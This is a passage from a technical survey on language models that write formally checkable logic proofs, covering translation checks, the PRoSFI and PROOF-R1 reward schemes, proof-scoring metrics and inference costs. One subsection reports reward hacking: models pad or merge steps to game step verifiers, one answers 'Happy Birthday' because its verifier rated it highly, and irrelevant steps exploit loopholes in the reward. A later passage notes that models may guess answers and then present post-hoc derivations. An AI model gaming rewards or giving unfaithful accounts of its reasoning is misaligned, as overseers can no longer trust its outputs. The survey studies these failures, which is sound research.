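| SymBa | every inference, and that each formula fits its subgoal | the translations used, and that the model overlooked no relevant sentence |
| Syllogism prover | every inference | the fixed templates that link sentences to formulas |
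| HERMES | proofs of selected steps or their negations | the translations, and all steps not proved in Lean |
| FLARE | nothing before the answer | the program, the simulated search and the answer |

Problems that are formal from the start carry no risk of mistranslation. In *SCOPE*, Zhou and Li (2026) gave a small model mathematical propositions as structured data. The model only chose operations, an exact calculator carried them out, and a template program wrote the Lean proof. Lean accepted proofs for 191 of 218 problems. The other 27 had no accepted proof, which is safer than a proof of the wrong statement.

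### Sentences or formulas

An inference step in English can still work when the premises use different words for the same thing, such as "gentle" and "kind". With a solver, the translator has to decide whether to use one predicate for both words, and that decision doesn't appear in the proof.

A prover that reasons in English can also make a mistake at every step, so its risk of error grows with the length of the proof. With a solver, the risk grows with the number of sentences to translate, however long the proof is. The ProofWriter problems in LINC's test had 18.8 premises on average. If a model had a 99% chance of translating each of 19 sentences correctly, independently of the others, it would get the whole theory right only 83% of the time. Many of those errors would affect distractors and do no harm, and SymBa avoids most distractors by translating on demand.

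A solver is therefore the better choice for long proofs from regularly worded rules, especially when a false "proved" is worse than a false "unknown". Inference in English is better suited to short arguments that depend on common knowledge. Lee and Hwang name EntailmentBank as a dataset that logic programs may not express well.

### Testing the translation

A program can find some errors without understanding the sentences. It can reject bad syntax and list predicates that appear in facts but not in any rule. If F2 had become `rugged(anne)`, `rugged` would be on that list. Some facts are irrelevant, so a listed predicate is not always an error, and a person or model still has to review the list.

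Translating the formula back into English tests its meaning. The misread R3 comes back as "Anyone who is young or rough is quiet", which differs from the original. The model that translates back should not see the original sentence, or it may copy that sentence instead of describing the formula. This test also misses errors. In HERMES, only statements that pass it reach the prover, yet human reviewers found that 14% of these statements on MATH-500 and 20% on AIME did not match the original step.

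A small imagined case can be more precise, such as a person who is young, not rough and not quiet. This person is compatible with "Young, rough people are quiet" but violates the misread version. Asking a model whether the English sentence allows such a person, and having a program check whether the formula does, would expose the error.

Trying to prove the negated goal as well as the goal can reveal a contradiction. Suppose the theory also states that Dana is not quiet. With the misread R3, a first-order prover could prove both "Dana is quiet" and "Dana is not quiet". If the English theory is consistent, the translation must be wrong. The contradiction affects every other goal too, because in standard logic any statement follows from contradictory formulas. When neither the goal nor its negation has a proof, the test can't distinguish a goal that the theory leaves undetermined from a translation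 that lost information.

LINC takes a vote over independent translations, which helps when their errors differ. But ten samples from one model may all contain the same misreading, so comparing the solver's verdict with one reached in English is also useful. On 182 FOLIO problems, at least one of LINC and chain of thought was wrong on 74. Both were wrong on only 21, and 16 of those 21 problems were ambiguous or faulty. Checking every disagreement would have caught at least 53 of the 74 and required reviewing 29% of the problems.

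## Training one model to write proofs a checker accepts

A modular prover uses separate calls to a language model for each step. Two systems from 2026 instead have a single model do all the reasoning and write out its steps separately. The model reads the whole problem, reasons freely in English, and then lists its steps, giving the premises, rule and conclusion of each. A program checks every step, and training rewards the model for steps that pass. *PCRLLM* (2025) had already called such answers proof-carrying outputs.

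*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) introduced PRoSFI, the first of the two systems. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduced PROOF-R1 six months later.

### Proof A as a list of checkable steps

Both systems receive every premise twice, as an English sentence and as a formula. R1, for example, would arrive as "Kind people are young" together with `∀x (kind(x) → young(x))`. The possible answers come with formulas too. After thinking, the model might write proof A like this, with ∧ standing for "and":

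```
[
 {"id": "s1", "dependencies": ["R1", "F1"],
  "conclusion": "young(anne)",
  "rule": "IMPLICATION_ELIMINATION"},
 {"id": "s2", "dependencies": ["s1", "F2"],
  "conclusion": "young(anne) ∧ rough(anne)",
  "rule": "CONJUNCTION_INTRODUCTION"},
 {"id": "s3", "dependencies": ["R3", "s2"],
  "conclusion": "quiet(anne)",
  "rule": "IMPLICATION_ELIMINATION"},
 {"id": "goal_true", "dependencies": ["s3"],
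  "conclusion": "quiet(anne)",
  "rule": "GOAL_BINDING"}
]
```

Each step may cite up to four given premises and earlier steps in total. The last entry links the proof to one of the possible answers.

PRoSFI's checker uses a solver such as Z3 to test whether each conclusion follows from the cited premises, as FoVer does when it labels steps. It ignores the name of the rule. PROOF-R1 runs the same test and adds two more. A rule check compares the step with a fixed list of inference rules, and a progress check rejects repeated conclusions, restated premises and statements that are true in every world. Here is how the two checkers would treat some changes to the list:

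| Change | PRoSFI | PROOF-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| `s2` cites only F2 | rejects, because Anne could be rough but not young | rejects |
| A new step infers "Bob is green" from F3 and R4 | rejects, because Bob need not be kind | rejects |
| `s1` names the wrong rule | accepts | rejects |
| A new step repeats `s1` | accepts | rejects |
| A new step infers "Anne is green" from F1 and R4 | accepts | accepts |

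In PROOF-R1, a later step can't build on a conclusion that failed. If `s1` doesn't follow from its premises, `s2` and `s3` also fail.

PRoSFI's checker would also accept proof A written as a single step from R1, F1, F2 and R3 to "Anne is quiet", because the conclusion follows from those four premises. PROOF-R1 requires each step to be one application of one rule, which is meant to prevent such jumps.

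### Rewarding the answer or the whole proof

Both systems are trained with reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model writes eight responses, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. GRPO, the standard version of this method, compares each response's score with the average for its group.

PRoSFI gives each response one score:

- 1.0 if the answer is right and every step passes
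- 0.3 if the answer is right but some step fails
- 0.1 if the format is right but the answer is wrong
- 0 otherwise

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on 769 problems from ProverQA. This is a synthetic dataset in which a language model writes the stories and the theorem prover Prover9 ensures the logic is correct. They excluded problems whose answer was "uncertain". One baseline was rewarded only for its format and final answer, and another had to write complete proofs in Lean.

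The table shows percentages for ProverQA's hard problems and for a harder set that the researchers generated. A response counts as sound if its answer is right and another model, GPT-OSS-120B, finds no error in the reasoning.

| Training | Hard: right answer / sound | Extra hard: right answer / sound |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer | 91.3 / 22.0 | 87.0 / 11.9 |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.3 / 33.1 | 83.2 / 10.5 |
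| PRoSFI | 93.0 / 76.1 | 91.9 / 56.1 |

Before training, the model answered 46.0% of the hard problems correctly and gave sound reasoning for 9.0%. Rewarding correct answers doubled its accuracy, but only about a quarter of the right answers came with sound reasoning. In one of its errors, the premises established that a man called Alvaro faced adversity and that he either stayed motivated or pursued his goals. The model concluded that he overcame the challenge, which is a natural ending to the story but doesn't follow from the premises. With PRoSFI, about four fifths of the right answers came with sound reasoning.

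The answer-rewarded model didn't have to write a list of steps, so some of the gain may come from the format alone. But formal output isn't enough by itself. Only 13.8% of the Lean baseline's responses to the hard problems earned the full reward, and the proofs that compiled were often a single command that had little to do with the English reasoning.

GPT-OSS-120B seems a reasonable judge. Chen and colleagues read ten responses from each of the two main systems and found its verdicts right for the answer-rewarded model and slightly too strict for PRoSFI, where it faulted one response for citing an unnecessary premise and another for misnaming a rule.

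PRoSFI also improved reasoning on Knights and Knaves, puzzles in which each person always lies or always tells the truth. On puzzles with eight people, one more than in training, 80.9% of the PRoSFI-trained model's responses were sound, compared with 47.9% for the answer-rewarded model.

### Giving each step its own credit

A single score for the whole response doesn't show which step was wrong, so other work grades the steps separately. *Logic-Verified GRPO* gives each step credit according to Z3's result, and *Rubric as Reward* scores the answer, the validity of the steps, the format, the use of premises and the completeness of the reasoning. In mathematics, *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* reports that step rewards beat answer-only rewards in most settings.

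PROOF-R1 computes two kinds of credit for every step. *Step credit* starts from the checker's result:

- 0 if the step is malformed
- 0.1 if it is well formed but its conclusion doesn't follow
- 0.3 if it follows but fails the rule check or the progress check
- 1.0 if it passes everything

Some rules are harder to apply than others, so the program subtracts the average score of recent steps that used the same rule. It keeps this average between 0.3 and 0.7.

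*Answer credit* is positive if the response does better than its group on the final answer and negative if it does worse. Only steps that support the answer receive it. The program finds these steps by following citations backward from the last entry to the given premises. Zhang and colleagues call them the answer-supporting dependency closure. In proof A, the closure contains `s1`, `s2` and `s3`. "Anne is green" would be outside it because no later step cites it.

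Step credit has three times the weight of answer credit. Suppose the average for implication elimination is 0.6 and the answer credit is 0.5:

| Step | Score | Step credit × 3 | Answer credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne is young | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Anne is green | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Anne is young (again, uncited) | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |

Zhang and colleagues first taught the model the format with worked examples and then trained it on ProverQA. They gave the same formal premises and output format to every method, so their comparison isolates the reward better than the PRoSFI experiments do. These are the results with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct across all difficulty levels, in percent:

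| Training | Right answers | Steps that follow | Steps that pass the rule check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked proofs | 47.0 | 66.4 | 19.9 |
| Reward for the answer | 47.3 | 68.1 | 12.5 |
| PRoSFI's reward | 59.6 | 62.6 | 15.2 |
| PROOF-R1 | 62.8 | 70.2 | 41.2 |

PROOF-R1 clearly helped the model apply the rules it named. It had only a small effect on whether the steps were valid at all, since 67.6% of them already were before training.

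The last two columns measure steps rather than whole proofs, so they are higher than proof accuracy would be. With the stronger Qwen3-8B, 94.4% of PROOF-R1's steps passed the rule check, about five percentage points more than with the best alternative. At that rate, if failures were independent, about a quarter of five-step proofs would contain at least one failed step. Qwen3-8B's answers were nearly all correct with every method, and two pipelines that call the model repeatedly, LogicAgent and Graph of Verification, had slightly higher answer accuracy than PROOF-R1.

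In Zhang and colleagues' tests, PRoSFI answered 38.6% of the hard problems correctly, against the 93.0% that Chen and colleagues reported. The two figures aren't comparable, because Zhang and colleagues wrote their own version of PRoSFI when the original code wasn't public, trained it differently, and offered "uncertain" as a third answer. The answer-rewarded baseline is also suspiciously weak, since it got 23.5% of the hard problems right and guessing among three answers would get 33%.

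In an ablation on the hard problems, Zhang and colleagues removed each kind of feedback in turn. The table gives the percentage of right answers, followed by the percentage of steps that passed the rule check:

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full PROOF-R1 | 44.9 / 19.4 | 92.6 / 90.2 |
| Without step checks | 37.9 / 11.7 | 90.3 / 57.7 |
| Without the closure | 41.4 / 16.7 | 89.6 / 85.7 |

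The step checks matter most for step quality. The closure adds a few points to both measures. The training signals for valid steps and right answers partly conflict. In the last layer of the smaller model, the changes they would produce pointed more than 120 degrees apart. Learning to write valid steps is therefore a somewhat different task from learning to reach the right answer.

The training also improved results on other datasets. On ProofWriter, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 80.9% to 94.9%, and the share of steps passing the rule check rose from 51.8% to 85.5%. On 51 problems from FOLIO, accuracy rose by only two percentage points, but the share of steps that follow logically rose from 64.5% to 82.6%.

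### Earning rewards with useless steps

Whenever a model is rewarded for its steps, it may learn to write steps just to earn the reward. This problem is well documented for learned verifiers. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that split simple operations into many tiny steps to raise the share marked correct, and others that put a whole solution into one step to get a perfect score. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports that with two comparison verifiers, rewards rose quickly while outputs became repetitive and accuracy fell. The paper's own verifier, which ties the reward for each step to the final outcome, avoided this. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a model learned to answer "Happy Birthday" because its verifier rated that answer highly.

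A solver rejects text that isn't a valid step, but it accepts any number of valid steps that don't help prove the conclusion. PRoSFI's scoring removes the incentive to add them, because an extra valid step doesn't raise the score and an extra invalid one lowers it from 1.0 to 0.3. The scoring instead favors fewer, larger steps, and only the limit on citations restrains this.

PROOF-R1's progress check prevents repeated steps from earning positive step credit, because a repeated step scores 0.3 and the average subtracted from it is never below 0.3. But an irrelevant step such as "Anne is green" scores 1.0, and the average is never above 0.7, so its step credit is always positive. Being outside the closure only excludes the step from answer credit, which also means it avoids a penalty when the answer is wrong.

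The closure also relies on the model's own citations. If `s3` cited "Anne is green" as an extra premise, its conclusion would still follow, and the step would pass the rule check as Zhang and colleagues define it, which requires only that the necessary premises be present. The irrelevant step would then count as support for the answer. Large-scale padding doesn't seem to have happened, though, since the smaller model's responses averaged 354 tokens before training and 355 after.

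*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SPRING, a system that directly rewards steps that add new information. A step counts as novel if it follows from the premises but not from the earlier steps alone. For example, once the model has derived "Anne is young", it gets no reward for "Anne is young or green". Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 73.7% of logic-grid puzzles with this reward and 61.4% without it. Its successful solutions also shortened from 35 steps to 22.

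Novelty suits these puzzles because solving one means filling in the whole grid, so almost any new deduction helps. But in a theory with many distractors, "Anne is green" would be just as novel as "Anne is young", even if only one of them helped prove the goal. SPRING's steps also don't cite premises. The solver checks each step against the entire theory, so if the model wrote "Anne is quiet" first, it would pass as valid and novel without a proof.

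### Certifying a conclusion without recording how the model reached it

Zhang and colleagues prove that if every step in the closure follows from its citations, the premises entail the answer. In their argument, the first conclusion rests only on given premises, the next rests on those and the first conclusion, and so on up to the answer. The result assumes that the formulas match the sentences, the premises don't contradict each other, and the software works. The last assumption looks safe, because three other logic programs rechecked all 18,734 steps that Z3 had accepted in one batch of outputs and agreed with it every time.

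The guarantee covers the conclusion but not the thinking that came before the list. SI's traces are faithful by construction because the answer has to come from the recorded steps. Here the model could guess "Anne is quiet", or recognize a familiar pattern, and then look for a proof. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) discusses evidence that models sometimes write their reasoning after settling on a conclusion. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) uses a judge model to look for cases where a model guesses during its hidden reasoning and then presents a careful derivation.

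PROOF-R1's training does little to close this gap, because it assigns credit only to the text of the listed steps. The free reasoning before them receives no direct reward or penalty. PRoSFI's single score applies to the whole response, but its checker checks only the list. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the list may not cover all of the reasoning. A response can therefore pass every check and still contain a bad argument in English.

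A valid proof is enough for someone who wants to know whether a contract's terms imply an obligation, even if the model found it by a lucky guess. But the proof may not show what the model relied on, so it is much less useful for predicting how the model will behave on the next contract.

A system can still make its *decision* depend on the proof by accepting an answer only when the proof passes the checker. Chen and colleagues tried a version in which the model writes several responses and a program picks one that passes. If none passes, the program takes a majority vote. The share of sound responses grew with the number of attempts. A stricter system would report "no proof found" instead of taking a vote.

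This doesn't work when the answer is "unknown", because there is no proof to check. PRoSFI avoided the problem by leaving out those questions, and PROOF-R1 defines its task as choosing an answer that the premises entail.

A bigger limitation is that both systems receive the theory and the possible answers in formal notation, so a solver could settle most of these problems without a language model. The experiments show that small models can learn to write proofs a checker accepts, but not that they can do so from English sentences alone. SPRING has the model write the formal premises itself, and *LogicReward* translates the model's ordinary reasoning for a theorem prover. Both can therefore introduce translation errors, as the solver pipelines can.

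Formal premises also make the problems easier. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to argue for the goal, against it and for "unknown". Lean checked the first two arguments, and each argument received its own credit. Adding formulas to the input raised average accuracy on six datasets from 80.7% to 90.0% before any training. Training raised it to 92.7% with rewards for right answers, and to 91.9% even with random rewards. Separate credit for each argument raised it to 93.7%, and the full system, which also repairs failed proofs using Lean's error messages, reached 96.5%. The formulas therefore added 9.3 points, while training and repair together added 6.5.

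## Scoring proofs when several are correct

A checker that rewards a model during training tests each step directly. Many benchmarks instead compare a system's proof with a reference proof, which is unfair when a goal has several correct proofs. Suppose the reference for "Anne is quiet" is proof A, and a system returns proof B, which derives "Anne is young" from her being rough instead of her being kind. Proof B is valid but scores badly:

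- *Exact match* gives 0.
- *Overlap of steps* gives 1/3. The two proofs contain three different steps between them and share only the last.
- *Overlap of leaves* gives 2/5. Together they use five given premises (F1, F2, R1, R2 and R3) and share F2 and R3.

This would matter less if invalid proofs always scored lower, but they don't. Here are four answers scored against proof A:

| Answer | Matches A exactly | Matches A or B exactly | Step overlap | Leaf overlap | Valid trace |
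|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof B | no | yes | 1/3 | 2/5 | yes |
| Proof A plus "Anne is green" (from R4 and F1) | no | no | 2/3 | 4/5 | yes |
| Proof A without F2 in the last step | no | no | 1/3 | 3/4 | no |
| Proof A with its two steps swapped | yes | yes | 1 | 1 | no |

The third answer derives "Anne is quiet" from "Anne is young" alone, although R3 also requires her to be rough. It scores the same as proof B on steps and higher on leaves. The fourth uses "Anne is young" before deriving it, so its trace isn't connected, but it still gets a perfect score on measures that ignore order.

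### Matching any listed proof

The simplest remedy is to list every correct proof and accept an exact match with any of them. *PRover* (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) introduced this criterion along with the first system to write proofs for RuleTaker. PRover predicts which facts and rules belong to the proof and how probable each arrow between them is. An optimization program then picks the most probable arrows that form a connected graph. PRover doesn't write intermediate conclusions, so proof A is three arrows: F1 → R1, R1 → R3 and F2 → R3. A separate classifier gives the verdict.

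These are PRover's scores on RuleTaker questions, in percent. Each of the last three columns requires an exact match for the whole proof:

| Proof depth | Verdict | Premises | Arrows | Verdict and proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 98.6 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| 1 | 99.0 | 93.3 | 95.1 | 93.1 |
| 3 | 99.1 | 82.3 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 76.0 | 65.1 | 65.1 |

The verdict is almost as accurate at depth 5 as at depth 0, while a third of the proofs are wrong. But exact matching doesn't show how wrong they are. On average, PRover got six of the seven arrows right in a depth-5 proof. Among its depth-5 proofs with the wrong premises, 42% left some out but added none, and 25% added some but left none out. Exact matching gives both kinds a 0, although a proof with a missing premise has a gap and one with an extra premise may still contain a complete argument.

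ProofWriter and FaiRR use the same criterion. When Tafjord and colleagues compared ProofWriter with PRover, they also ignored intermediate conclusions, because PRover has none. Under that rule, a proof that cites R1 and F1 but concludes "Anne is green" would still match proof A.

The criterion also needs a complete list of proofs. A program can produce this list for ProofWriter's small artificial theories, but nobody can list every acceptable argument for a science question.

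### One reference tree

EntailmentBank has only one tree per question. Its official scoring program first pairs the nodes of the predicted tree with those of the annotators' tree, using the given premises beneath them, and then computes four scores:

- *Leaves*: does the tree use the same given premises?
- *Steps*: does each conclusion have the same premises directly below it?
- *Intermediates*: is each intermediate conclusion similar enough in wording? A trained similarity model called BLEURT must give the pair a score above 0.28.
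- *Overall*: is everything above correct?

The first three also give partial credit through the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted items that are in the reference) with recall (the share of reference items that the system predicted).

Proof B would score even lower here than on simple step overlap. It derives "Anne is young" from R2 and F2, while proof A derives it from R1 and F1, so the program can't use a shared premise to pair the two conclusions. The last step then fails too, because one of its premises is unmatched.

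Yang and colleagues warn that these scores don't account for other valid trees, especially for long proofs. They consider the leaf score less affected, because different valid trees often use the same given premises. Their system, NLProofS, chose exactly the annotators' premises for 58.8% of goals with distractors, but matched the whole tree for only 33.3%. Its F1 score for steps was 47.2, but 77% of a sample of its steps were judged valid when checked by hand. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but the gap suggests that many of the steps marked wrong were sound.

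### Scoring a set of proofs

Another approach is to have the system produce every proof. In RuleTaker's depth-5 dataset, about 87% of questions have a single proof, but the share with several rises from 7.2% at depth 0 to 23.1% at depth 5. *MULTIPROVER* (Saha, Yadav and Bansal, 2021) extends PRover to predict a set of proofs. The better of its two versions generates one proof at a time, taking the earlier ones into account, and stops when it produces an empty graph. Because the proofs have no natural order, training pairs predicted proofs with reference proofs to minimize the total error.

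Scoring a set takes three measures:

- *Precision* is the share of predicted proofs that exactly match a reference proof.
- *Recall* is the share of reference proofs that the system found.
- *Full accuracy* is the share of questions with the right verdict and exactly the right set of proofs.

If proofs A and B are both references, a system that returns only B gets a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2 and no credit for full accuracy. If it also returns an invalid proof, its precision drops to 1/2.

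Taking PRover's three best proofs reduced precision to 33.3% and full accuracy to 0, because it always returned three proofs and the additional ones were wrong. Compared with the original PRover, multiPRover raised full accuracy from 81.2% to 85.5%, recall from 84.0% to 89.0%, and precision from 87.1% to 89.1%. Since precision rose, most of the additional proofs were correct.

Recall is useful when someone wants to know every way a contract could create an obligation, but it penalizes a system for leaving out other proofs even when the user needs only one sound argument. Saha and colleagues calculate that a perfect system that gave one proof per question would reach a recall of only 92%.

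### Valid steps and useful steps

Checking the steps themselves avoids the need for a list of proofs. The program with which Saparov and He check reasoning on PrOntoQA asks three questions about each step:

1. *Is it valid?* A step is strictly valid if it follows by the rules of inference that the reference proofs use. It is broadly valid if it needs another sound rule, and otherwise it is invalid.
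2. *Is it atomic?* An atomic step applies one rule of inference once. A step that isn't atomic skips something.
3. *Is it useful?* A step is "misleading" if it starts from part of the reference proof but reaches a conclusion outside it.

In the running example, the steps would fall into these types:

| Step | Type |
|---|---|
| R1 and F1 → Anne is young | strictly valid, atomic, useful |
| R4 and F1 → Anne is green | strictly valid, atomic, misleading |
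| R1, R3, F1 and F2 → Anne is quiet | strictly valid, skips a step |
| R5 and R1 → Blue people are young | broadly valid, because it combines two rules without a fact |
| R4 and F3 → Bob is green | invalid |

A single proof score combines two abilities that can be scored separately, drawing valid conclusions and planning the proof. The GPT-3 models that Saparov and He tested were good at drawing valid conclusions but weak at planning. When several valid steps were available, the models sometimes took a misleading one and then often never returned to the proof.

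A proof counts as correct if some path of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the goal. Saparov and He report four versions of this score. The strict version accepts only steps that are strictly valid, atomic and useful. One looser version also accepts skipped steps, another also accepts broadly valid steps, and the loosest accepts both.

Steps off the path to the goal don't count, so a proof can be scored as correct even if it contains invalid steps. This is reasonable for testing whether the model found a proof, but it hides careless reasoning elsewhere in the output. He and Roy's hand check of LogicTree has a similar limitation, because the system removes its dead ends before anyone reads the proof. A person who checks only the chain that reaches the goal can accept proof B without a reference, but can't assess the steps the system discarded.

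The usefulness test still depends on a reference proof. This causes no trouble in PrOntoQA, where each goal has only one proof. But if a theory has two routes to the goal through different intermediate conclusions, the test would mark a useful step as "misleading" when the system takes a different route from the reference.

### LogicGraph and coverage

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, combine step checking with a complete list of proofs. Their 900 problems have between 2 and 19 proofs each, with an average depth of about six steps. (Their comparison of datasets credits ProofWriter with one proof per problem, which is wrong, since some of its questions have thousands.)

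They define a proof by its given premises. A set of premises S is a *minimal support* for a goal G if S entails G and no smaller subset of S does:

```
S ⊢ G,   and   S′ ⊬ G for every S′ ⊊ S
```

"Anne is quiet" has two minimal supports, {F1, F2, R1, R3} from proof A and {F2, R2, R3} from proof B. Adding R4 to either would make it non-minimal. Two derivations from the same premises count as one proof, so rewording or reordering the steps doesn't raise a model's score.

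The researchers build each problem backward from its goal so that they know every proof in advance. They choose a form of inference that could produce the goal, create the premises it needs, and repeat. Expanding an intermediate conclusion a second time gives another proof. To prevent accidental proofs, they give each new premise a fresh symbol unless they deliberately share one. A language model then turns the formulas into a story, and the theorem prover Prover9 checks the result.

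To score a response, a language model separates its proofs and translates their steps into formulas. The same prover, Prover9, then checks whether each step follows from the premises it cites, and whether the goal follows from the given premises that the proof uses. The second check alone would accept a proof that uses the right premises but contains invalid steps.

This method agreed with human annotators on 98.8% of steps and 95.2% of whole proofs. Gemini 3 Pro, used as a judge without a prover, agreed on 86.1% and 83.9%, even though it also had the reference proofs. The test isn't fully independent, because the annotators were four of the paper's authors. In one published error, a judge rejected a valid step that combined several operations. In another, the judges accepted a response that omitted the rule connecting two facts to a conclusion, apparently because they supplied the rule themselves.

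Wu and colleagues tested 16 models and settings, asking each for as many independent proofs as possible. Selected results follow, in percent. A "family" is a group of proofs that share intermediate inferences.

| Model | Problems with at least one valid proof | Valid among proofs written | Reference proofs found | Families found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.1 | 90.1 | 59.6 | 79.4 |
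| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 91.2 | 76.9 | 45.8 | 69.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8 | 73.4 | 51.1 | 69.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 61.7 | 47.8 | 15.7 | 30.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 61.0 | 52.0 | 16.5 | 31.4 |
| o3 | 58.3 | 50.8 | 17.9 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, without thinking | 29.6 | 13.9 | 8.2 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.6 | 9.7 | 6.0 | 10.0 |

The models date from 2025, so current ones may do considerably better. The paper classes GPT-5.1 as a general model rather than a reasoning-oriented one, which may partly explain GPT-5.1's low scores.

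Wu and colleagues conclude that models settle on one route and fail to explore others, and that this gets worse as the number of possible proofs grows. The first claim is well supported. In one example, o3 wrote several valid proofs, but they were all the same proof in different words. Its precision was 100%, even though it had found only one of four proofs. Evaluations should therefore report the number of distinct proofs alongside precision.

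Gemini 3 Pro found 70.0% of the proofs when a problem had two to four, and 48.5% when it had eight or more. The drop is partly an effect of the arithmetic, since the model found more proofs per problem in the second group (at least 3.9, compared with at most 2.8) but had more to find. It was also slightly more likely to find at least one proof in the second group.

### Right verdicts with wrong proofs

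Checking the proofs behind a system's correct verdicts can greatly change how we assess it. Kazemi and colleagues read the proofs behind 50 correct verdicts from chain of thought on ProofWriter and found that only 28% of the proofs were correct. With a sample of just 50, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 42%, but even 42% is low.

The main error was inventing facts or rules, which occurred in 48% of the problems. For the goal "The bear does not see the squirrel", the model misapplied a rule that anyone who sees the mouse chases the bear, and concluded that the bear chases the mouse. It then cited a rule that anyone who chases the mouse sees the squirrel, and answered "false". The theory contains no such rule, and none follows from it. Two other kinds of error were common:

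- *Ignoring a condition.* The theory says that anything nice and green is white. The model concluded that Charlie is white because Charlie is green.
- *Drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow.* From Erin being rough and a rule that rough things are quiet, the model concluded that "Erin is not nice" is false. The verdict is right, because the theory states that Erin is nice, but it doesn't follow from the premises the model cited.

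Invented premises mostly led to the right verdict, which would be surprising if the model invented them at random. Kazemi and colleagues suspect that the model exploits patterns in the data. In 9.2% of the problems that need at least one step, some rule's conclusion is exactly the statement to be proved, and in 98.9% of those the verdict is "proved". A model can use such a rule to answer correctly without checking whether the rule's conditions hold.

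PRover's depth-5 results show the same kind of gap, but smaller. Scoring verdicts may be a good substitute for scoring proofs on a dataset designed to remove shortcuts, such as PrOntoQA, but on a new dataset the only way to know is to check some proofs.

### A scoring procedure

A good procedure reports the different kinds of error separately:

1. *Label accuracy.* Report it for each verdict, along with how often the system confuses one verdict with another.
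2. *Connection.* A program checks that every premise in a step is given or appears as an earlier conclusion. Report the share of connected traces.
3. *Step validity.* If the theory comes with formulas, as in the synthetic datasets, a solver checks each step against only its cited premises. Otherwise, people judge a random sample, without seeing the verdict or a reference proof. Report the share of valid steps, and separately the share that skip something.
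4. *Redundancy.* A program follows the citations back from the goal and counts the steps it never reaches, as well as repeated conclusions. A solver can also remove each given premise in turn and test whether the goal still follows from the others.

*Proof accuracy* is then the share of provable and disprovable problems with the right verdict and a complete chain to the goal, in which every premise is available and every step is valid. Redundant steps don't lower it. The four answers from the beginning of this section now score as follows:

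| Answer | Connected | Valid steps | Redundant steps | Correct proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof B | yes | 2 of 2 | 0 | yes |
| Proof A plus "Anne is green" | yes | 3 of 3 | 1 | yes |
| Proof A without F2 in the last step | yes | 1 of 2 | 0 | no |
| Proof A with its two steps swapped | no | 2 of 2 | 0 | no |

The last row applies when the order of the steps matches the order in which the system reasoned. Some single-shot systems write the final step first because of their output format, so the steps in their proofs need sorting before the connection check.

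The verdict "unknown" needs its own row in the results because past scoring has treated it oddly. In the data PRover used, the reference for an unprovable goal was a failed branch of the search, which the system had to reproduce exactly, even though one failed branch doesn't show that no proof exists. Tafjord and colleagues replaced these references with the word "None", as did Sanyal and colleagues for FaiRR. A system now gets full proof credit on these goals if its verdict is right, so FaiRR's label accuracy and proof accuracy on them are both 99.6%.

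About 8,000 of the 20,000 questions in ProofWriter's depth-5 test set have no proof. In the open-world version, a program that always answered "unknown" would therefore have a proof accuracy of about 40%. The effect on real systems' scores is smaller but still misleading. On the closed-world version, single-shot ProofWriter, trained up to depth 3, has a proof accuracy of 88.9% overall but averages only about 81% on the questions that have a proof.

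An "unknown" answer should get proof credit only if it comes with evidence that a program can check. In an open-world theory, this evidence is two countermodels, one where the goal is true and one where it is false. A correct "unknown" without such evidence counts toward label accuracy but not proof accuracy. Evaluators should also report the share of provable and disprovable goals that the system labeled "unknown", which shows how often "unknown" only means that the search failed.

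## Counting the cost in calls, time and accuracy

A modular prover can call a language model hundreds of times for a single proof. The original version of SI is an extreme case, because its selecting model scores every sentence in the theory each time it picks a premise. Suppose a theory starts with 20 sentences, each step needs three premises, and the system runs five steps. The theory grows by one sentence per step, which gives this count:

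```
sentences over five steps    20 + 21 + 22 + 23 + 24  =  110
scored for three premises    3 × 110                 =  330
inferences                                                5
total model evaluations                                 335
```

Chain of thought needs one generation for the same problem.

A selector that outputs sentence labels avoids the scoring. In Creswell and Shanahan's version, each step takes one call for selection, one for inference and one for the halter, so five steps take 15 calls. A beam search that keeps three traces and generates five candidates for each produces 5 candidates in the first step and 15 in each of the other four, or 65 in total. Each candidate needs a selection, an inference and a score from the value function, which makes 195 calls. Running the halter on the three kept traces after each step brings the total to 210.

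LAMBADA's cost depends on which subgoals it visits. Its fact check uses two calls per attempt and makes a second attempt if the first settles nothing. For "Anne is quiet", the calls are:

| Goal | Fact check | Rule selection | Goal decomposition | Sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne is quiet | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Anne is young | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Anne is kind | 2 | – | – | – |
| Anne is rough | 2 | – | – | – |

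That makes 19 calls for a two-step proof, assuming the search tries R1 before R2.

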